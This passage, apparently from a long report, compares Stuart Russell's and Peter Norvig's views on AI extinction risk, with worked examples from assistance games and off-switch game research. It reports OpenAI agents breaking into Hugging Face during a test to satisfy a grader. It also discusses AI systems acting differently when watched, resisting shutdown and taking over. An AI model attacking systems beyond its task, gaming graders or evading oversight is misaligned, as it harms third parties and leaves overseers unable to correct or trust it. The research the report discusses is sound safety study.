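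Agüera y Arcas and Norvig could fairly cite these figures as support. The broad measure rose at about its usual rate while the score on one test rose sharply, much as in the example of the sums. Models score poorly on a test until they reach the level it requires, and then a little more ability can raise their scores a lot.

But the same figures show that a steady trend offers little reassurance. The best ARC-AGI-3 score rose from almost nothing to nearly two-thirds in less than six months, while Epoch's index rose at its ordinary pace. Someone following only the index would have known that models were improving, but not that they would be able to do this by September. The trend can also get steeper. Epoch found that the best score on its index rose about 90 per cent faster after April 2024 than before.

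Neither measure shows how dangerous a model is. A model that can solve puzzles can't necessarily seize a power station, and a point on Epoch's index has no natural meaning, so equal gains in two different years needn't be equally important. On the same day, the ARC Prize Foundation also scored GPT-6 Astra at 99.9 per cent, using a setup with features that OpenAI had designed to help the model manage its context, the information it can draw on while it works. That score isn't comparable with other models' scores on the standard setup, but it shows that changing the software around a model can add 37 points without enlarging the model, a gain that a study of model size would miss.

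### Does the arrival of AGI change the risk?

AGI's arrival, as Agüera y Arcas and Norvig define the term, does not change how likely extinction is. That risk depends on what AI systems can do, what people let them do and whether anybody can stop them, not on whether ChatGPT is called an AGI. People who warn about AGI usually have a much more capable machine in mind, so it would be a mistake to conclude that AGI is safe because it arrived in 2023 and humanity is still here. It would be just as wrong for a pessimist to conclude from Norvig's essay that the more capable machine has been built.

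General systems can still be dangerous in ways that narrow ones can't. Deep Blue could play chess, but it couldn't help anyone make a poison. Norvig worries that somebody might ask a future chatbot how to make a pathogen that would kill a billion people, and that the chatbot could make a good guess from its general knowledge of biochemistry even if nobody had published the answer. That ability would be just as dangerous whether people called the chatbot AGI or fancy autocomplete.

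Russell defines AGI much more demandingly, as AI that matches or exceeds humans in every area. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig don't claim that such AI exists, and they call building a superintelligence "a whole other project". Russell doesn't think it exists either.

If AGI in Russell's sense did arrive, extinction would be more likely than it had seemed before. Start from his estimate that the present push for it has about a 25 per cent chance of succeeding. To keep the arithmetic simple, ignore every other way in which AI might kill everyone, and suppose that such a system would do so with a probability of 10 per cent:

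- Before anybody knows whether the push will succeed: 0.25 × 0.10 = 2.5 per cent
- After it has succeeded: 1 × 0.10 = 10 per cent

The 10 per cent is invented, but the risk would rise fourfold with any figure that stayed the same after the system arrived. The figure might change, however. If the system readily let people correct it or switch it off, that would be a reason to lower the estimate, though a clever enough system might behave well only while people were watching.

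## Does human-centered AI answer the extinction worry?

A powerful machine is much less dangerous if it lets people correct it, which depends partly on the objective the company gives it. Norvig and Russell both think that choosing the objective is now harder than optimizing it. Norvig treats the choice as a matter of design, fairness and inclusion, while Russell thinks it also determines whether people stay in control. Norvig's approach would prevent many failures, including some deadly ones, but it doesn't include a way to stop a machine that resists correction. Russell has proposed one that works in theory, under assumptions that may not hold.

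### Norvig's questions

Norvig told Stanford HAI in 2021 that the pressing questions were what to optimize, for whom and how fairly, and that AI courses prepare students badly for them. A teacher gives students a tidy problem, the data and the objective, so they think their job is to get the highest score. At work they have to choose the objective and collect the data themselves, and they get credit for solving the users' problem, however simple the model.

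Suppose a hospital wants a program that shortens its waiting list. An engineer who treats that as the whole objective can succeed by scheduling the quickest operations first. Norvig's questions would lead her to ask what the hospital really wants (presumably healthier patients), who would wait longer under her plan, and whether the records leave out people who rarely see a doctor.

His concerns go beyond fairness. The Foresight Institute's summary of a talk he gave while at Google lists lethal autonomous weapons, along with fairness and privacy, among the subjects becoming more prominent in discussions of AI.

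In his later interview with Info-Tech Research Group, Norvig said human-centered design aims for products that augment people instead of replacing them. Full automation can still leave people in control, as in a lift, where the passengers choose the floor. The levels for self-driving cars leave out this possibility because they put automation on a single scale, on which the driver does less at each step until there is no driver.

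Norvig gave the example of accountants. In the 1980s, people predicted that spreadsheets would eliminate 90 per cent of them. That didn't happen, because adding up columns was a small part of the job, and accountants spent much more of their time working out which number belonged where. He thinks today's AI may be the first tool that can do that messier work, so accountants shouldn't be too reassured by this example.

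### Russell's uncertain machine

As an alternative to the standard model, the fourth edition of AIMA proposes machines that pursue people's objectives while remaining uncertain what those are. In the McKinsey podcast *Why we need to rethink the purpose of AI*, Russell explained that such a machine would learn by watching what people do, because their choices are evidence of what they prefer. The evidence is imperfect. Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, made a losing move against the program AlphaGo, but a machine shouldn't conclude from that that he wanted to lose.

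Russell imagines asking a machine for a coffee at the George V, a Paris hotel where a cup costs €13. If the machine's fixed objective is to get coffee, it buys one. A machine that is unsure how much its user minds the price comes back and asks whether she still wants it or would rather wait ten minutes for a cheaper one from around the corner.

The mathematical version is an *assistance game*. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines it as a game between a human and a robot who receive the same reward:

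R(s, a_H, a_R; θ)

Here, s is the state of the world, a_H and a_R are the human's and the robot's actions, and θ stands for what the human wants. In the coffee example, θ includes how much she minds paying €13. Only the human knows θ. The robot starts with a probability for each possible θ and revises it as it watches her. Because they share the reward, she has a reason to teach the robot and it has a reason to learn, though nobody has made teaching or learning a goal.

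### The off switch

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-wrote, applies this idea to shutdown. A robot considering an action has three options. It can go ahead without asking, for instance by disabling its off switch. It can switch itself off. Or it can tell the human its plan and wait for her to allow the action or switch the robot off.

Suppose the action is worth +10 to her with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. She knows which, but the robot doesn't. Its three options have these expected values:

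- Acting at once: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2
- Switching itself off: 0
- Letting her decide: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

The robot does best by waiting for the human's decision, because she will stop it only when the action would be bad for her. This depends on her knowing something about whether the action would be bad for her. If she pressed the switch at random, the robot would do at least as well by deciding for itself.

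The advantage shrinks as the robot becomes more certain. In the table, the two payoffs stay the same and only the probability that the action is good changes.

| Robot's probability that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of letting an informed human decide | Gain over the robot's next-best option | Human error rate that wipes out the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 | 6 | 43% |
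| 90% | 7 | 9 | 2 | 18% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 0.2 | 2% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0% |

A robot that is completely certain gains nothing by asking the human. It also loses nothing by asking if she never makes mistakes, but even the slightest drawback to waiting would then be a reason to go ahead without her.

### When people make mistakes

The last column assumes that the human chooses wrongly with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. At 60 per cent, letting her decide is worth

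6(1 − e) − 8e = 6 − 14e

This falls below zero once she is wrong more than 43 per cent of the time, and the robot then does better to switch itself off. At 90 per cent, it does better to act without asking if she is wrong more than 18 per cent of the time. At 99 per cent, that threshold falls to about 2 per cent.

Sometimes a machine should ignore the human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which shouldn't offer the child a big red off switch. The worry is that a machine that is 99 per cent sure but wrong would treat competent adults like the toddler when they most need the switch.

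Designers can't solve this by making the machine doubt everything. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a machine with more uncertainty than the evidence justifies is less useful, and that making it defer reduces its usefulness more when it has more actions to choose from. They also note that in their model the machine can learn about the objective only from the human's decision. If it had another source, it might disable the switch, consult that source and then decide for itself.

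Their calculations for fallible humans assume that the robot's beliefs follow a bell curve and that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls such assumptions typically unrealistic and works out what the robot will do for any pattern of belief and error. This makes the theory more general, but researchers still have to find out what mistakes real people make.

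### When the machine knows more

Even a perfectly rational human may not be in a position to judge. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, another paper with Russell as a coauthor, give an example about deleting files. The user knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The assistant doesn't, but it knows whether the code it has obtained is meant for the old version or the new one. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

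| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| **Version 1.0** | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| **Version 2.0** | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks permission without saying which code it has, she should refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, for an average payoff of 1. If it instead runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, she can infer from the question that the code is new and prevent the crash. The average payoff rises to 1.75, so she is better off with an assistant that sometimes acts without asking her.

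A real assistant could tell her which code it has. Garber and colleagues prove that if the assistant can pass on everything it has observed, it can always leave the decision to a rational human. Passing on one fact about some code is easy, but passing on everything it has observed in a million lines is much harder. They also show that giving the human more information, or allowing limited communication, can sometimes make the assistant defer less. An assistant that knows everything the human knows never needs to defer.

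That last result is awkward for anyone who hopes to control a superintelligence this way, because people want an off switch in case the system doesn't share their objectives. If it did share them, its refusal to ask would do people no harm.

### More than one person

The basic assistance game has one human, so Norvig's question about whose interests the machine serves arises only when there are more. Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020), again including Russell, study that case in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, where a robot acts for several people who may want very different things. They point out that results from voting theory apply, so people may have reason to mislead the robot about their preferences.

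Suppose Ann wants a shared office at 18 degrees and Ben wants it at 22. A robot watches each of them use the thermostat alone for a day, then sets it halfway between their two settings. If both choose the temperature they want, the robot chooses 20. If Ben turns the dial to 26 on his day, the robot chooses 22, which is what he wanted, but he has to sit through a day at 26 degrees. Fickinger and colleagues examine how far such drawbacks discourage people from misleading the robot.

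Their robot tries to maximize the sum of everyone's payoffs, which is one answer to the fairness question but can sacrifice a few people for the benefit of many. Russell told McKinsey that machines could feasibly learn what each of the world's eight billion people would like the future to be, noting that Facebook already had profiles of a couple of billion. Even with perfect models of everyone, somebody would have to decide how to weigh people's wishes against each other. Whoever owned the models could also use them to manipulate people.

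### From Minecraft to chatbots

For years researchers had solved assistance games only in toy worlds with about ten possible goals, such as collecting lemons. Anything larger seemed hopeless because the machine had to plan while allowing for a vast number of goals, and it needed an accurate model of how people behave. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, including Russell, made progress on both problems in *AssistanceZero* (2025), using Minecraft, a computer game in which players build with blocks. The human player could see the plan of a house, but the assistant had to infer it from more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possibilities.

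A standard learning method failed because most of the blocks the assistant placed or broke early in training were wrong, so it learned to do almost nothing. Rewarding it only for its own work helped a little, but the researchers warn that this could be dangerous because the assistant might gain by doing the job itself and preventing the human from building.

They succeeded by training a network to predict the finished house and the human's next actions, and letting the assistant plan with those predictions. In simulations, the assistant built about a quarter of each house and cut the simulated human's actions from 245 to 179. Real players rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate an expert and 4.0 for the expert. In one example, it built the walls too high, then removed the other extra blocks after the player broke one.

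Minecraft is an easier setting than most real ones. The goal stays the same, a player can remove a misplaced block, and the assistant never has to choose whether to let somebody switch it off. The imitating assistant is also a weaker baseline than a modern chatbot, since it had only the first stage of the usual post-training. Laidlaw and colleagues left out the stage that uses people's ratings because it didn't suit the game.

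They hope to replace that stage in language models, because people can be fooled into rating bad answers highly. In their plan, the assistant talks to a model playing a user with a task in mind, and another model judges from a written description whether the assistant completed the task. The assistant could earn a reward for asking a good question, but not for merely convincing the user. But somebody has to write the descriptions, and the judge has no basis for rewarding anything they leave out, so the difficulty of stating objectives completely would return in the training data.

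In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (July 2026), the human's best action generally depends on what the robot currently believes about her goal, so she has to track its beliefs. Laidlaw and colleagues avoided this in their formal model by assuming that she considers only her goal and the state of the world. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (July 2026) gives efficient ways for a human and an assistant to learn good joint strategies over many rounds, but the human has to follow an algorithm too, which chatbot users don't. These results weaken the objection that assistance games are impossible to compute, but a building game and some proofs are still a long way from showing that the method would control a leading language model.

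### Which failures would each approach catch?

Norvig's questions are best at catching harm to people who aren't the customer. One example is the "boss from hell", a program that reads every email a worker sends. Anyone who asks whose interests the program serves will notice the workers. An assistance game with the employer as its only human might not help the workers at all, because the machine would learn how the employer prefers to spy on them.

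Russell's approach is better at handling problems that the designers didn't foresee. A cleaning machine that is unsure whether noise matters has a reason to ask before it starts work at midnight, even if no engineer considered the neighbours. But it won't ask if its starting beliefs rule out the possibility that the neighbours' sleep matters.

Some versions of human-centered AI emphasize control more than Norvig's does. In *Human Centered AI*, the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman (2021) argues for software that users can understand and direct. He contrasts it with Pattie Maes's vision of a software agent that acts without being asked, based on its user's interests. He blames designs that put autonomy first for stock market flash crashes, deadly failures of missile systems in the second Iraq War, fatal accidents with self-driving cars and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes. So human-centered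 design can address lethal failures as well as unfair ones. Its weakness is that people need time to understand what is happening before they can take over, and a flash crash lasts only minutes.

Norvig also wants outside checks. He told Info-Tech Research Group that he had joined an AI safety board at Underwriters Laboratories, which certifies electrical goods. When people feared that electricity would kill them, the company's sticker on a toaster reassured them, and manufacturers volunteered for testing because customers trusted it. Certification could catch many dangerous products, but a sufficiently capable AI system, unlike a toaster, might behave differently when it is being tested.

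The Hugging Face break-in would have been difficult for either approach to prevent, because it happened during an internal test, before there was a product to certify or a customer to consider. A machine of Russell's kind should have asked before attacking another company. But OpenAI's agents knew the attack was outside their assigned tasks and were trying to satisfy a grader, so ignorance of what people wanted doesn't explain what they did. Uncertainty about people's wishes restrains a machine only if it is already trying to fulfil them. The robot in an assistance game does this by definition, because it shares a reward with the human. A company would have to train a real system to do it, and then find a way to check that the training had worked.

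## Why do Russell and Norvig judge the danger differently?

Russell and Norvig disagree less about the danger than some of their statements suggest. They have twice published the argument that machines with badly chosen objectives could escape control, and they have signed many of the same warnings. But Russell now wants governments to prohibit superintelligence until developers can show that it's safe, while Norvig agreed when an interviewer described him as gently optimistic.

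### What each has said about extinction

The earliest account of Norvig's private opinion comes from a forum commenter who had spoken to him at a conference in 2012. The commenter recalled, without much confidence, that Norvig thought AGI was probably a few centuries away and that getting a good outcome from it could be pretty hard.

In January 2015 Russell and Norvig signed the Future of Life Institute's letter on robust and beneficial AI. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, names both among the early signatories. Russell is also the first of ten authors on the version that AI Magazine printed, and he wrote the accompanying research agenda with Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark.

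That year Norvig also answered a question from the website Edge, which asked nearly 200 writers what they thought of machines that think. In *Ask Not Can Machines Think, Ask How Machines Fit Into The Mechanisms*, Norvig (2015) granted that pessimists have "a valid point" when they say nobody knows how to build large AI systems safely, but he added that this is true of other large systems too. His most serious concern was that machines would displace workers too quickly, increasing unemployment and inequality. He expressed doubts about Good's intelligence explosion and didn't discuss extinction.

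In May 2023 Russell and Norvig both signed the one-sentence statement on extinction. The Center for AI Safety confirmed the signatures by email or personal contact, and its press release introduces the two together as having written the standard AI textbook. Norvig thus publicly agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. His signature is the best direct evidence of his opinion, though people can sign a sentence without weighing every word. Bruce Schneier, a security expert who also signed, later said he had been thinking about the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war and hadn't focused on the word "extinction".

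Norvig spoke to Info-Tech Research Group around the textbook's thirtieth anniversary in 2025. He said the dangers were real and bad things would happen, but that the good would outweigh the bad. He said Yudkowsky saw even more danger than Geoffrey Hinton did.

In October 2025 Russell signed the call to prohibit superintelligence, and Fortune (2025) named him among the more notable signatories. It's unclear whether Norvig signed, since the Future of Life Institute has counted more than 134,000 signatures and news reports name only a few famous people.

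| Date | Norvig | Russell |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Co-writes the textbook's pages on the end of the human race | Co-writes the same pages |
| 2012 | Second-hand: AGI is centuries away, and a good outcome could be hard to get | |
| 2015 | Signs the letter on beneficial AI; names unemployment and inequality as his most serious concern | Signs the letter and co-writes its research agenda |
| 2020 | Co-writes the passage on the gorilla problem | Co-writes it too; says in June that extinction is not "particularly plausible", because he expects people to act on early warnings |
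| May 2023 | Signs the statement on extinction | Signs the same statement |
| About 2025 | Real dangers, but the good will outweigh the bad | |
| October 2025 | Unclear whether he signed the call for a prohibition | Signs it |
| February 2026 | | Humanity would lose a conflict with an AI it couldn't control |

Norvig doesn't seem to have published a probability of extinction, and we shouldn't treat his silence as a low estimate. His remark that the good will outweigh the bad doesn't imply one either, because it could describe the likeliest outcome or the average of all the possible outcomes. Suppose AI has a 95 per cent chance of doing 10 points' worth of good and a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone, which scores −1,000. The likeliest outcome is good, but the average is terrible:

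0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × (−1,000) = −40.5

He also told Info-Tech about a meeting where economists and AI researchers forecast economic growth about twenty years ahead. The median forecast was around 10 per cent, but forecasts ranged from 1,000 per cent to the complete destruction of civilization. He didn't give his own forecast.

Russell's 75 per cent is his estimate that the present push for AGI will fail, so it isn't a probability of extinction either. Without an extinction estimate from each man, we can't tell whether Russell thinks extinction is twice as likely as Norvig does, or a hundred times. We can, however, compare their priorities and remedies. Russell's main concern is losing control, and he wants developers to prove that a system is safe before they release it. The concerns Norvig listed for Info-Tech were misinformation, bad actors with more powerful tools, and inequality. He would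 rely on existing law, companies' own policies and outside certification.

### Russell's argument

Russell has made the same argument in several interviews. It has four premises:

1. Companies are trying to build AI that is more capable than people, and greater capability brings greater power.
2. Nobody knows how people could keep power forever over something more powerful than themselves.
3. If such a system's objectives differ from people's, the two will be in conflict, and people will lose.
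4. The rewards of AGI, and the race to build it first, push companies and countries on anyway.

He put the second premise to CNN as a question in May 2023, and asked it again in almost the same words in a February 2026 interview with Hindustan Times, *AGI will improve life, but it still several major breakthroughs away*. There he also said that if countries treat AGI as an arms race, everyone loses, whoever gets there first. He told Sinha that by a rough calculation AGI could increase the world's output tenfold, and that this prospect acts like a very powerful magnet.

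One reason to expect the conflict in the third premise is that designers leave things out of an objective. Russell also told CNN that language models may pick up goals from the human writing they are trained to imitate. People write for purposes such as selling something or winning an argument, and a good enough imitator may end up with similar ones. He admitted that nobody knows whether today's models have goals of their own.

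The second premise describes what people know now, so research could make it false. The fourth need not hold, as Russell accepts. He reminded Sinha that scientists decided not to clone humans and that countries phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer.

The argument also leads more directly to a loss of control than to extinction. Russell has described how people could lose control without any conflict. He estimates that sustaining civilization has taken about a trillion person-years of teaching and learning, in an unbroken chain over tens of thousands of generations. He told the World Economic Forum that if machines ran civilization, people would lose the incentive to learn how it works, and the chain could break. That would be an existential catastrophe but not necessarily extinction.

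### Timelines

Russell has long been more doubtful than Norvig about current methods, so their disagreement about the danger doesn't seem to come from Russell expecting superhuman AI sooner. Shortly after giving the BBC's Reith Lectures in 2021, he told the World Economic Forum that the median expert expected general-purpose AI around 2045. He described himself as "a little more on the conservative side" and thought it would take the work of several Einsteins. In February 2026 he told Hindustan Times that AGI was still several major breakthroughs away and that he had never believed larger language models would achieve it. If the current push fails, he expects AI research to slump for about a decade.

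Norvig, by contrast, thinks today's systems already have the key property, generality. He told Info-Tech Research Group that he and Yann LeCun, a deep learning pioneer, largely agree on what these systems still need, such as better reasoning and a better connection to the physical world. But LeCun wants to start again with new systems, while Norvig wants to keep improving the current ones.

These forecasts are about different machines. Norvig hasn't said when he expects one that beats people at everything, and he might expect it later than Russell does. But if the forum commenter remembered correctly, Norvig thought in 2012 that AGI was centuries away, and he says the progress of the past few years surprised him. If he had been calm because AGI seemed distant, he should have become much more worried. He may have become somewhat more worried, since he signed the statement on extinction half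 a year after ChatGPT came out. Even so, inequality was on his list of worries both in 2015 and a decade later.

Russell worries even if the danger is far off, because he thinks people need the time to prepare. He told CNN that researchers would have to redevelop AI on a different foundation, with new theory and algorithms, and then sell the results in competition with the old kind. He cited estimates that fewer than 100 people were working on this, while tens of billions of dollars went into the old approach.

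Suppose superhuman AI is forty years away and the new foundation will take fifty. That leaves ten dangerous years. Now suppose superhuman AI is only ten years away, but ordinary engineering makes each new system as controllable as it is capable, so there is no dangerous gap. A person who expects AGI early but thinks control will be easy can therefore be less worried than one who expects it late and thinks control will be hard.

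### The meaning of AGI

Russell and Norvig appear to contradict each other partly because they define AGI differently, and Russell's definition is far more demanding. It would be odd to be terrified of AGI if the term means ChatGPT. Norvig told Info-Tech Research Group that people's ideas of AGI vary by five to seven orders of magnitude, or a factor of at least 100,000.

But the two still disagree when Norvig discusses the sort of machine Russell fears. In the Edge essay, Norvig considered Good's ultraintelligent machine and the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "speed superintelligence", a mind that thinks as well as any human but a thousand times faster. Neither impressed him. He never used the term AGI in the essay, so his verdict didn't depend on a modest definition of it.

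### Career

Norvig ran large teams at NASA and Google, while Russell has spent most of his career at a university. Norvig told McGovern and Eaton (2016), in *AI Profiles*, that his hardest professional decision was to move in 1998 from doing his own research to leading 200 people at NASA. When he manages that many, he said, he has to "trust my teams to do the right thing". He was proud that his search team at Google had helped billions of people with trillions of questions.

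Norvig's career may have made him more confident that organizations catch their own mistakes. His interview with Info-Tech Research Group offers some evidence of this. He said that the big AI companies have AI policies and that, in his experience, people inside them take these seriously and drop or delay projects that haven't passed review. Russell hasn't had the same chance to watch such reviews work.

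But many people in industry share Russell's fear. The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed the statement on extinction, while Wooldridge, who finds a machine takeover implausible, is a professor at Oxford. Norvig has also criticized his own industry, telling Info-Tech that technology companies tend to be idealistic and don't guard enough against bad uses of their products. He gave social media as an example.

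Russell's opinion may also have shaped his career, rather than the other way round. By 2023 he had been thinking about how to control superhuman machines for about a decade, and he founded a research centre to work on the problem. Nothing either man has said shows that money or position changed his mind, so explaining their views by their careers is conjecture. A cynic could still say that Russell has an interest in keeping the danger in the news, and that Norvig, who still had a post at Google when he spoke to Info-Tech, had an interest in playing it down.

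### Temperament

Calling Norvig cheerful and Russell gloomy does little to explain their disagreement if the only evidence of Russell's gloom is his opinion about AI. We would need to know how Russell reacts to other alarming claims.

He often reacts coolly. When Hindustan Times asked whether AI's energy use was repeating the mistakes of the Industrial Revolution, he said the media were a bit overexcited. By his figures, data centres use about 2 per cent of the world's electricity, and AI accounts for 10 to 20 per cent of that, or 0.2 to 0.4 per cent of the total. He said data centres use at most a tenth as much water as golf courses, and that water is nothing to worry about. He is also enthusiastic about what AI could do for science, health care and teaching.

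Russell doesn't enjoy the theatrical side of the subject either. According to Fortson, he won't give an interview until the journalist agrees not to illustrate it with a Terminator. Fortson finds this a little ironic, since Russell was behind *Slaughterbots*, a 2017 film in which swarms of tiny drones hunt people down. Norvig is tired of the Terminator too. He told Info-Tech Research Group that three years earlier every article about AI had shown the robot with glowing red eyes, and joked that now the robots were only going to steal your job.

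Norvig has grim worries too, such as a chatbot that helps someone make a pathogen. Temperament may affect how each man talks, but there is little evidence that it determines what either fears.

### Tools or rivals?

The Edge essay offers a better explanation, because in it Norvig answers much of Russell's argument directly. He accepts that an AI system will go wrong if people describe their desires wrongly, but he thinks people have always made this mistake. In his example, the framers of the US Constitution wrongly specified what the country wanted, and over 600,000 people died in correcting the error with the Thirteenth Amendment, which abolished slavery. The internal combustion engine has served humanity well, but it has also brought pollution, political conflict over oil and a million deaths a year.

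These examples show that a familiar problem can be enormous, but they don't show that AI will be no worse. In each case the people who discovered the mistake were still in charge, so they could fight a war over the Constitution or put a filter on an exhaust pipe. Russell's second premise is that people might not still be in charge if an AI is sufficiently powerful. Norvig mostly assumes they will be, rather than arguing for it. He calls computers "tools of our design", and says that adding AI to a complex world "doesn't fundamentally change things". His example of autonomy is the traffic light that replaced a policeman, but traffic lights don't try to stop engineers from adjusting them.

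Norvig has a stronger reply to the first premise, that greater capability brings greater power. He complains that Good's argument "fetishizes" intelligence as a single superpower, when the smartest person isn't always the most successful. Norvig once spent an hour reading the news about the Middle East and thinking, without finding a solution. He is fairly sure that Bostrom's speed superintelligence wouldn't have found one either. It would have done a thousand hours of human thinking in that hour, but that is only about six months of full-time work, and diplomats have spent far longer on the problem.

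He also points to problems that no amount of cleverness can solve. To be sure of finding the best combination of *n* yes-or-no choices, a computer may have to try all 2ⁿ combinations. Because 2¹⁰ is 1,024, a machine a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more choices in the same time.

This does limit what a superintelligence could do, but a machine can beat people without a perfect plan, as Stockfish does at chess. How much intelligence would help in a takeover depends on whether taking over is more like making peace in the Middle East, which requires the consent of millions of people, or more like stealing a password, which requires nobody's. It probably involves some of both, since a machine would have to persuade some people and get past others.

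Russell and Norvig even draw different lessons from social media. Norvig told Info-Tech Research Group that the industry hadn't foreseen the addiction and misinformation that came with it, but he is encouraged that people have talked about safety in AI "right from the start".

Russell thinks social media shows what happens when a machine pursues a fixed objective. He told the World Economic Forum that an algorithm designed to maximize clicks can learn to change its users so that they click more. Suppose a user clicks on one in ten moderate articles, or 10 out of 100. The algorithm could instead send her 20 increasingly angry articles, of which she clicks on only one, and turn her into someone who clicks on three in ten of the next 80, for a total of 25 clicks. These figures are invented, and Russell concedes that the real evidence is only suggestive, because the companies keep the data to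 themselves. But if he is right, the outcome gets worse as the algorithm gets better, and talking about safety early doesn't fix that unless somebody changes the objective.

The two men also respond differently to systems that nobody understands. Russell asked CNN to imagine a language model as a chain-link fence with about a trillion links, covering 500 square miles. Training adjusts the links until the model predicts the next word well, but nobody knows how the result works inside. Publishing the settings of all the links wouldn't help, he said, because the company that built the model doesn't understand them either. Norvig agrees that modern software is too complex for people to understand, but he hopes AI can understand it for them. He imagines asking it to read a million lines of code, find the security holes and explain how to fix them. He was talking about ordinary software, though,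 and a company that used one AI system to check another would need a reason to trust the checker.

Norvig co-wrote the textbook's warnings, and the forum commenter remembered him saying that good outcomes could be hard to get. He seems to regard control as a hard engineering problem of a familiar kind. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich expressed this attitude more boldly in an essay for the same collection, excerpted in MIRI's *Edge.org contributors discuss the future of AI*. He saw a danger in machines that give autonomy and resources to machines they have designed, but he thought that in practice it is easy to limit what a new system can use, because engineers do it every day when they test things.

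The Hugging Face break-in makes the word "easy" hard to defend, though OpenAI responded much as Norvig would expect. So far, people have been able to correct such mistakes. Russell and Norvig disagree about whether people could still do so with much more capable systems, and no incident with today's systems can settle that.

### Who has to prove what?

Norvig and Russell also differ over what to do while the danger is uncertain. Russell thinks developers should have to prove their systems are safe, and he complained to Hindustan Times that restaurants face far more onerous rules than those proposed for AI companies. He had already told CNN that nobody can show large language models are safe, because nobody knows how they work. A strict requirement to prove safety would keep such models off the market until the science improves.

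Norvig is more willing than Russell to release a product and learn from the results. He told Info-Tech Research Group that the software industry had chosen to move fast without guaranteeing that its products were safe, and that society had accepted the losses from hacking and extortion. He said that may have been a good choice, but more powerful attacks might now call for more reliable systems. He doesn't want to slow the industry down, but he suggested that the engineers who build the most powerful models might need certification, as civil engineers do before they build a bridge. He also thinks existing law could cover most of the issues, because murder, for example, is illegal whatever technology the murderer uses.

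Punishing companies after the fact works for harms that courts survive. A judge can punish a company whose product kills a hundred people, and the punishment will make other companies more careful. No one could punish a company that had killed everybody, so a law against extinction has to work the first time. Accepting losses and learning from them also works only when someone is left to learn. This is sensible for hacked bank accounts, since the bank can refund the customer and fix the security flaw.

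Russell and Norvig may therefore want different standards of proof because they disagree about whether people could correct a powerful AI's mistakes. If people could, each mistake under Norvig's approach would do some harm but help improve the technology. Otherwise, Russell is right to demand proof in advance, even if that means a long delay. This explanation is also conjecture, since neither man has given it himself, but it fits their record better than timelines or temperament do. It would also explain how they could sign the same sentence in 2023 and still want such different rules.

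## What do other textbook authors and their coauthors say?

Russell and Norvig published the same warning but want different rules. It is hard to judge whether that is unusual, because there are few other pairs of textbook coauthors who have both spoken about the danger.

Yoav Shoham and Kevin Leyton-Brown, who wrote *Multiagent Systems*, don't seem to have taken a prominent position on extinction risk, though either may have signed an open letter. The same is true of David Poole and Alan Mackworth. Mackworth does speak about AI policy. UBC Computer Science's *Can Canada constrain AI?* (2026) announces an interview in which he discusses the difficulty of regulating AI, whether age-based bans make sense, and how developers train chatbots to flag dangerous users. These topics all concern present systems, but discussing them doesn't show what he thinks about extinction risk.

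### Sutton and Barto

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto wrote *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction* (1998), the standard text on its subject. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a number called a *reward* that measures how well it did, and learns which actions bring more reward. This fits Russell's standard model closely, since the designer supplies the reward and the machine maximizes it. Barto taught Sutton at the University of Massachusetts in the late 1970s, and they shared the 2024 Turing Award, computing's highest honour.

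Axios' *Pioneers of reinforcement learning named Turing award winners* (2025) reports a joint interview with Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton in March, when the award was announced. Both thought current fears about AI were overblown, though they expected highly intelligent systems to cause upheaval while society adjusts. Barto saw many opportunities for AI to improve people's lives, "assuming sufficient caution is taken".

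Barto seems to mean that condition seriously. In *Pioneering reinforcement learning researcher contemplates AI's future*, he told Brodsky that alignment is a "non-trivial problem" and that he had no prescription for it. He wants designers to specify rewards carefully so that a system doesn't come up with something unexpected and possibly harmful, the problem illustrated by the dust-dumping vacuum cleaner. He also sees no use in making human-level intelligence a goal.

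Barto is harsher about what companies are doing now. He told the Financial Times that releasing software to millions of people without safeguards is "not good engineering practice" (quoted in The Verge Today). He also complained that business incentives drive the companies. Of these authors, he sounds most like Wooldridge, who made much the same complaint when he compared AI to the Hindenburg.

In BetaKit's *New Turing Award winner Richard Sutton calls doomers “out of line”*, Sutton agreed that people shouldn't believe everything a chatbot tells them, but he blamed gullibility rather than the technology. He thought governments could do more to train people for new jobs, and said he wouldn't work on military AI. On the larger fears, he said "the doomers are out of line and the concerns are overblown." His biggest fear was that people would make AI a scapegoat for the world's problems.

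That September, Sutton told a conference in Shanghai that people and organizations who benefit from fear of AI were stoking it, according to the Shanghai government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025). Russell rejected this kind of explanation when he spoke to NDTV a year later. He said Sam Altman had warned of extinction before OpenAI existed, and that in 1951, when there were no technology companies to own shares in, Alan Turing expected machines to take control. His examples show that people feared AI before they had a financial interest in it, though a company could still profit from that fear today.

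### Sutton on succession

You might expect someone who calls the fears overblown to think that people will stay in charge. Sutton thinks they probably won't. In a September 2025 interview, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that "succession to digital intelligence or augmented humans is inevitable", and gave four reasons:

1. No government or organization dominates the world, and people don't agree on how to run it.
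2. Researchers will eventually discover how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at human-level intelligence, so they will reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

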